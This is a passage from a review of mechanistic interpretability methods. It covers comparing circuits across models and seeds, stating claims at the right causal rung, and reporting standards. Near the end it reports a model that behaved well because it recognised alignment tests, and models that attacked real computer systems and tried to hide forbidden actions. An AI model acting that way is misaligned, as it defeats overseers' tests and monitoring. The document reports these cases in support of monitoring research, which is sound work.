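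Their alternative is to keep drawing prompts until the evidence reaches a fixed standard, which limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim to 5%. In practice, it accepted the 855 claims in only 0.1% of trials. The number of prompts needed varies with the inverse square of the distance from the cut-off, so a set that clears the cut-off by one point needs about four times as many as one that clears it by two.

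Comparing two models takes more evidence than describing either one. Finding one set of two heads that works shows that a model needs at most two. To show that it needs at least two, researchers have to rule out each head on its own. In a group of instruction-tuned models, this took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. He and colleagues could determine the exact minimum number of heads for only six of 16 combinations of model and task. They found that naming a country's capital takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but exactly three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions. All three models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

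### How a comparison rule can create overlap

Other studies compare circuits by their members instead of their size, and the method of comparison can determine the result. Sheng and Fu isolated this effect by keeping the circuits fixed and changing only how they compared them. Their ordinary and sparse transformers differ in more than their seeds, however, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much two runs of the same training setup vary.

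Sheng and Fu listed the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.67, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. If all 1,024 heads in each model were tied, this rule would pick the same ten heads both times and produce a perfect overlap. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a shared head out of ten.

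They also compared groups of connections, defined by layer and component type but not head number. The overlap was 0.16, compared with 0.155 for random selections weighted by the same scores. The arbitrary numbering of heads can't explain such a low overlap. However, two groups count as the same only if they are in the same layer, so a model that did the same computation one layer later would not match.

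High overlaps also need a baseline before they can show that a method is reliable. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit from the same network twice, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. But for the sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, because there were so few groups to choose from that almost any two selections would have overlapped heavily.

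Even if two separately trained models run exactly the same algorithm, their lists of head numbers would probably overlap only about as much as expected by chance. A high overlap would be surprising and a reason to check how the lists were made. A fair comparison first has to match the heads by what they do.

### From small models to large ones

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made this kind of comparison across sizes of Pythia. They divided the Mary and John algorithm into three steps: induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, these steer the name movers, and the name movers write the answer together with copy suppression heads. For each step, they calculated:

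share = (effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step) / (effect of ablating all heads that could have contributed to it)

These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models of every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also stayed stable through the rest of training once the circuit had formed, even though individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model kept performing the task.

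The match was not perfect. The larger models use duplicate-token heads, but Pythia-160M doesn't. Copy suppression heads help with the task in Pythia, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right answer. Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names already have high scores when these heads act, so the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one. The heads have the same general function in both families, but a label such as "negative name mover", which describes their effect on this task, would have been wrong for Pythia.

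The study found that larger models have larger circuits, but it used only one training run per model size, and all the Pythia models learned from the same data. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks, but there were so few model sizes that only the highest value is clearly distinguishable from chance. By He and colleagues' measure, different runs of Pythia-160M can need anywhere from one head to five, so a difference between single runs of two model sizes may come from their seeds. There is stronger evidence that the algorithm is stable than that the circuit grows with model size, though Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

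Successor heads, which map an item in a sequence to the next one, were earlier evidence that a function can recur across model families. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested what each head would write if it attended to an item in a sequence. They ran a token such as "Monday" through the model's first MLP layer and the head's OV matrix, converted the result into logits, and checked whether "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day. They counted a head as a successor head if it passed this test on more than half of the tokens in a collection of numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

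About two-thirds of the collection is numbers, so a head could qualify without being able to continue any other kind of sequence. A closer study of one head in Pythia-1.4B suggests a more general mechanism. The head relied on features for the last digit of an item's position in its sequence, and one such feature was active for "2", "32", "second" and "February" alike. Gould and colleagues report similar representations in other models and describe their findings as evidence for a weak form of universality.

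Researchers can't use a small model to study a behaviour that it lacks. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions. They had to work on the large model directly because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the large one did so 68% of the time. They could still use attention patterns and patching at that scale. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the direct support for the right letter, and patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance.

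Explaining these components was harder than finding them. Some heads attended from the end of the prompt to the right letter, and Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads used a general signal for "the Nth item in a list". Reducing the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions each didn't hurt performance on ordinary questions. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the simplified signal recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so it must be partly specific to the usual letters. The evidence that the methods scale comes from one model and doesn't imply that other large models have the same heads. However, Luger and colleagues described an "answer selection head" in Claude Haiku 3.5 that also finds the right option and copies its letter, so at least two unrelated models contain heads with this function.

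### Comparing models without describing the algorithm

All these comparisons depend on someone's description of the heads, and several descriptions may fit the same circuit. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without saying what it is. Their idea is that if they do, one model should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles altered versions of itself. The test works as follows:

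1. Make a variant of each model by changing components that lie outside its circuit. The variant should still use the original algorithm.
2. Check whether the first model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second model. Closeness means how well a linear formula can convert one set of representations into the other.
3. Do the same for the second model.
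4. Repeat this for n rounds, and let s be the number of times that a model was closer to its own variant.

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

There are 2n comparisons. If a model's own variant wins half of them, s equals n and the congruity is 1, so the comparisons don't distinguish the two models. If it wins 18 out of 20, the congruity is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. Each algorithm decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and was 0.01 between the two groups. Congruity can therefore distinguish closely related algorithms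 from unrelated ones, at least in models built for the purpose.

On the Mary and John task, congruity averaged 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B works like Pythia-160M on this task, so interpreting the smaller model would be enough.

This conclusion needs more support. Models in one family share their training data and most of their design, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. A more decisive test on trained models would compare two models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from two families that use the same one. The low score between the families is also hard to interpret, because Tigges and colleagues describe Pythia's circuit in much the same three steps as GPT-2 small's. The score may reflect finer differences, such as the changed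 effect of copy suppression, or differences unrelated to the algorithm. The test also still requires some circuit analysis, because researchers have to know which components lie outside the circuit before they can make a variant.

### Induction in protein models

Models trained on data other than text are a harder test of universality. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two transformers trained to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, often with mutations in one copy. Both models could restore a missing amino acid from the other copy more than 99% of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79% when they differed.

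In ESM-3, 149 of 1,152 attention heads appeared consistently in the circuits for mutated repeats. Of these, 99 attend a fixed distance forwards or backwards, much as a previous-token head does, and 43 attend preferentially to particular amino acids. The remaining seven are induction heads, which attend from the gap to the matching position in the other copy and are the first heads to raise the score of the right amino acid. Both models also have neurons that respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, which probably helps the models match copies that have mutated.

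"Induction head" has a slightly looser meaning in the protein models. In a text model, the head attends to the token that *followed* an earlier copy of the current one. The protein models use context from both directions and the current amino acid is missing, so the head has to line up the two segments by their surroundings. In both cases, the head finds a matching context and copies what is there.

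Some neurons in the protein model ESM-3 respond to amino acids that disrupt a common spiral shape in proteins, but Pomerants and colleagues found no such neurons in the other protein model, ESM-C. The difference probably comes from training, because ESM-3 learned from the structure and function of proteins as well as their sequences, while ESM-C learned from sequences alone.

### What sample of models a general claim needs

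Findings about simple functions have held up best across models so far. Heads that look at the previous token, continue a repetition or name the next item in a series occur in models of very different sizes, and the first two have close counterparts in protein models. Heads have formed at consistent points in training across the Pythia models. The depth at which heads occur has been roughly consistent at best. Circuit size and the effect of a given kind of head on a task have varied even between models that do the task equally well.

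Trott suggests that induction heads are so widespread because keeping track of earlier tokens is an obvious way to get better at predicting the next one. The same is true of the other simple functions. Training favours any network that acquires such a function, but the prediction doesn't depend on which head supplies it or how many heads share the work, so the starting weights determine those details. If this is right, we should expect less agreement between models on functions that are useful only for narrow tasks, or that a model could replace with something else.

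The number of training runs needed depends on how many exceptions a claim can tolerate. If a share u of all possible runs lacked some property, the chance that n random runs would all have it is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of exceptions that the evidence leaves reasonably open:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every training run examined has a certain kind of head, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that lack it is 63% for three runs, 28% for nine and 10% for thirty. So even when all nine of nine seeds have the head, more than a quarter of further runs might still lack it. Most circuit studies have only one run, for which the bound is 95%.

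This calculation applies only to more runs of the same recipe. Six sizes of Pythia share their data and design, so they are not six independent samples of language models. No list of all language models exists from which to draw a random sample, and Trott points out that the available ones exist for particular research or commercial reasons. The best researchers can do is vary whatever the claim is meant to generalise over. A claim about Pythia-160M needs several seeds, a claim about Pythia needs several sizes as well, and a claim about transformer language models needs families with different data and architectures. Each size or family should have more than one run where possible, since otherwise nobody can tell whether two models differ because of their design or their seeds. It makes sense to start with several seeds of a small model, because a property that varies between them is unsuitable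 for a general claim.

Trott argues that even if automated searches let researchers analyse each new model, they would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble one another. Comparing circuits is also difficult in practice because most developers release only one finished run of each model. For these models, researchers can look for the same function in other families but can't find out how much of what they see is due to the random seed.

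## Stating a claim at the scope its evidence supports

A researcher with one network and one set of prompts can still make a sound claim by stating no more than the evidence supports. Ordinary verbs make this difficult. "Head 5.3 tracks brackets" might mean that the head attends to brackets, that ablating it causes bracket errors, or that someone has worked out the whole mechanism. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose separating such claims with the vocabulary of causal inference, the study of how to infer causes from data.

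### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | Claim the evidence supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | A probe can detect refusal in this layer | This layer computes refusal |
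| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This edit would have caused refusal in this run | The same edit would work on other prompts |

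Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Attention patterns and probes belong to the first rung because they show only correlations. For example, a layer's activations may predict refusal only because an earlier layer influences both those activations and the refusal, in which case editing the later layer might not affect refusal. Ablation and patching can test whether it does, so they belong to the second rung.

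It is harder to say when evidence supports a claim on the third rung, which concerns counterfactuals. In medicine such claims cannot be checked directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without an edit, and so observe directly what the edit does in that run. Joshi and colleagues still consider most counterfactual claims about language models very hard to verify, because a researcher must also specify what stays fixed, and they leave open when patching amounts to a true counterfactual. Claims about concepts are the hardest to verify. For example, a researcher must establish which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm before they can say whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful.

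In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models compare the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 claims, 53.5% were worded at a higher rung than the method had reached. Papers on circuit discovery averaged 64%. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason.

These figures depend on how one reads conventional phrases. Joshi and colleagues placed "encodes" and "the circuit" on the third rung even when a paper hedged them. Treating such wording as harmless lowered the overall rate to 47.0%. "The circuit" also suggests there is only one circuit, which they elsewhere treat as a separate problem from the choice of rung. They stress that the study measures how readers could misunderstand the claims, not whether the findings are reliable.

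### Estimands and equivalence classes

An invented finding illustrates the other two terms in the proposal. Suppose a model has to finish lines of Python, each missing one closing bracket, such as "print(max(2, 7)". Head 5.3 attends from the end of the line to the closing brackets already in it. When a researcher replaces the head's output with its average over other lines of code, accuracy on 500 test lines falls from 90% to 70%.

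An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the researcher's question. Here it could be:

effect = E[correct(x)] − E[correct(x) with head 5.3 ablated]

For a line x, correct(x) is 1 if the model's top token is the missing bracket and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all lines of the chosen kind, and the 500 test lines provide only an estimate of it. Replacing the head's output with zeros, or choosing longer lines, would define a different estimand. Two studies that made different choices could therefore correctly report effects of 20 and 35 points.

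An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. For example, head 5.3 may help the model work out how many brackets are still open, or it may just make another closing bracket more likely whenever the line already contains one. Both hypotheses predict that ablation will lower accuracy, because every test line is missing a closing bracket.

Testing the head on complete lines such as "print(max(2, 7))" would distinguish the two explanations. Ablating it should cause mistakes on these lines too if it helps the model keep count, but should do no harm if it only promotes closing brackets. Joshi and colleagues compare this situation to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet.

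How far researchers need to narrow the class depends on their goal. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the group of directions that together represent a concept, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual directions.

### Whether a method that works needs a guarantee

One objection is that interpretability methods have succeeded without any of this. Joshi and colleagues themselves list some of the successes. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, steering can make a model refuse requests, and probes can predict whether a text has positive sentiment.

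They reply that such successes often do not generalise. After researchers edit a fact stored in a model, the model may return to the old answer when someone paraphrases the question, and probes fail when the data change. If a method comes with a proof of what it can identify, users know which assumption to check and what to expect if it is false. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects, and the proof covers only those differences. If the topic changes whenever the sentiment does, the method cannot separate the two, and users can check for this before they rely on it.

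The reply shows why a method's past success is not enough in a new setting, but it does not show that a proof is the only remedy. Users can also test the method on data from the new setting, and Joshi and colleagues accept that thorough testing of this kind addresses part of the problem. They have not yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance, and they leave this to future work. Proofs are most valuable where tests are impractical, for instance because the inputs of concern are rare or don't exist yet. Joshi and colleagues agree that a method that works may be enough for exploratory research.

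### One finding at five strengths

The finding about head 5.3 could support claims of very different scope. The claim in each row of the table needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the claims above it.

| Scope | Claim | Added evidence |
|---|---|---|
| These prompts | In model M, replacing head 5.3's output with its average lowered accuracy from 90% to 70% on 500 lines with a missing bracket. | The ablation itself |
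| A described kind of prompt | Head 5.3 helps M to close brackets in one-line Python calls. | New lines of varied length and nesting, some of them complete, and ablations of random heads from the same layer |
| Ordinary text | Head 5.3 helps M to close brackets in code and prose. | A random sample of text with brackets, chosen without regard to the head |
| The training recipe | Models trained like M usually have a head that helps them to close brackets. | The same tests in several runs with different seeds, after matching the heads by function |
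| Transformers | Transformer language models trained on plenty of code usually have such a head. | The same tests in families with different data and architectures, with several runs of each where possible |

The first claim describes what happened in an experiment ("lowered"), while the second attributes a role to the head ("helps"). If ablating a random head in the same layer also caused an 18-point drop, the first claim would still be true, but there would be little reason to believe the second.

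The fourth claim omits the head's number because that number means nothing in another training run. The word "usually" is also necessary, because even nine successes in nine runs would not rule out many exceptions.

Without its reference to code, the fifth claim would become "transformers do this", which is false. A transformer trained only on text without brackets gets no training signal for closing them. Most claims about transformers in general have the same problem, because what a network learns depends on its training data.

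Researchers can widen the scope in a different order. A team that tested ten training seeds on only the original 500 lines could claim that the effect recurs across training runs on those lines, but not that it occurs on ordinary text in any of the resulting models.

None of the five claims describes how the head helps. The claim that head 5.3 counts closing brackets would need further evidence, even for the original prompts. The researcher would have to test complete lines and block only the head's attention to closing brackets, much as Crosbie and Shutova did with induction heads. If accuracy then fell by only 2 points, most of the head's effect would come from something else it does.

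### What to report

Sheng and Fu recommend that every study of circuit extraction report which graph it extracted and how, including the threshold and the rule for breaking ties. They also ask for a random baseline, any negative controls and the level at which it compares circuits. Other studies suggest further items. The table's entries continue the invented example.

| Item | Entry for head 5.3 | Reason to report it |
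|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Model M, seed 1, end of training | Trott explains why head numbers don't carry over to other seeds, and Tigges and colleagues saw a head gain and lose a role during training. |
| Prompts | 500 one-line Python calls, each with one bracket missing | Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one variant of a task may fail on another. |
| Unit | Whole attention heads | Sheng and Fu ask whether queries and keys are separate nodes. Li and Subramani found that important heads recur across prompts far more than important neurons do. |
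| Ablation | Average output over 1,000 other lines of code, at the last token only | Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. |
| Metric | Accuracy, and the logit of the bracket minus that of a line break | Xu found that an ablation can cut the logit difference sharply but barely change accuracy. |
| Threshold | Candidate heads gave closing brackets at least 30% of their attention | When Sheng and Fu raised the loss they allowed a circuit from 0.04 to 0.08, their ranking of three training conditions by circuit size changed. |
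| Tie-breaking | No ties at the threshold | Sheng and Fu found that an arbitrary rule for ties can make two models seem to share heads. |
| Controls | Ablating other heads in layer 5 one at a time cost 3 points on average | Crosbie and Shutova's random heads show that part of a drop can be general damage. |
| Uncertainty | 20 points, with a 95% interval of 16 to 24 | He and colleagues found that small samples of prompts can support false claims. |
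| Failed variants | Two other candidate heads had no effect | As Méloux and colleagues warn with the dead salmon, some of many tests will succeed by chance, so readers need to know how many there were. |
| Untested range | Longer programs, other languages, square brackets, other seeds | Joshi and colleagues often found results from one kind of data stated as if they were general. |

The interval for uncertainty comes from the results on individual lines. Suppose the ablation made the model fail on 110 lines it had got right and succeed on 10 it had got wrong. The net loss is 100 lines out of 500, or 20 points, and its standard error is:

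√(110 + 10 − 100²/500) / 500 = 10 / 500 = 2 points

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 100 lines and the same proportions, it would run from about 11 to 29. The interval reflects only the variation from sampling lines from one set of templates, so other templates or seeds could give results well outside it.

Some of these choices won't affect a particular claim, and researchers can show this by varying them. In Sheng and Fu's models, the ranking by circuit size stayed the same whether each head's queries and keys were treated as one node or two. The full list of choices can go in an appendix, but the model, the prompts and the kind of ablation belong in the sentence that states the claim, because other people will quote that sentence without the appendix.

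### Whether general claims should be the aim

Getting from the first claim about head 5.3 to the fifth would take a lot of work, and may not be worth it. A few models matter much more to society than the rest, so researchers could study each of those individually. Olah and colleagues saw this as the fallback if circuits did not recur across models.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example of a useful finding about a single model. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did not need to know whether any other model had a similar direction.

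Studying only one model removed the need to compare models, but the result still had to generalise to other inputs. Alignment tests are useful only if they help predict how a model will behave in real use, on prompts that nobody has tried. Developers also replace their models often, and each new one would need its own study.

Automation could make those studies more practical. Cammarata wants researchers to work directly on a network's own neurons and circuits and to have AI agents test explanations on a large scale. If agents could analyse each new model within days, researchers would have less reason to infer its circuits from those of an older one. Trott's point about comparing the resulting circuits would still apply, and researchers would need to check the agents' explanations, for the reasons Haklay and colleagues give. Automation would also make general claims easier to support, because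 agents could repeat an analysis on thirty training runs as easily as on one, if developers released those runs.

#### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, where measurable success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

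One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had worked on for much of 2024. The team judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. These scores improved, but the researchers could not say what the improvement meant. They learned more from a proxy task, which tested whether classifiers built on a few of these features coped better with unfamiliar data. They had expected this to be true, but it turned out to be mostly false. Nanda and colleagues also judge that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, though they don't call it useless or say that others should stop.

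Cammarata presents evidence against that judgement. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the vision model InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Knowing what individual neurons respond to is not enough to explain the circuits that connect them, but it removes one obstacle.

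Other critics object to the aim itself. A commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories, and that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* rejects the middle course and urges researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

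Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative beyond that task only if it rules out explanations that would work there but fail at the real goal. Suppose someone used head 5.3's output to warn programmers about missing brackets. If the head responds only to closing brackets, the tool could do perfectly on a test set of incomplete lines, then give false alarms on complete ones. Joshi and colleagues cite a real case in which autoencoder-based classifiers failed on unfamiliar data. That failure also supports the pragmatic approach, because a proxy task exposed it.

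#### Anthropic's revised priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Under the update, published on 3 December 2026, the team gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

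Lindsey's reasons come from the behaviour of recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers therefore need ways to monitor activations directly. They also need to find out why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

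Investigating an incident and monitoring a model require different kinds of claim. An investigator asks why one model did one thing on one occasion, and whether it would have acted differently if part of its context or internal state had been different. This scope is very narrow, but the question is on the top rung of the ladder. A monitor has to work on inputs that nobody has seen, including the rare ones on which the model misbehaves. Like the third claim about head 5.3, it therefore needs evidence from ordinary use, but it also needs evidence from cases of misbehaviour.

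Neither task depends on what transformers do in general. Similarities between models would still save work, because developers can reuse a model's monitor on its successor only if the successor represents the same things in much the same way. They can test this with each release by running the old monitor on the new model before building a new monitor.
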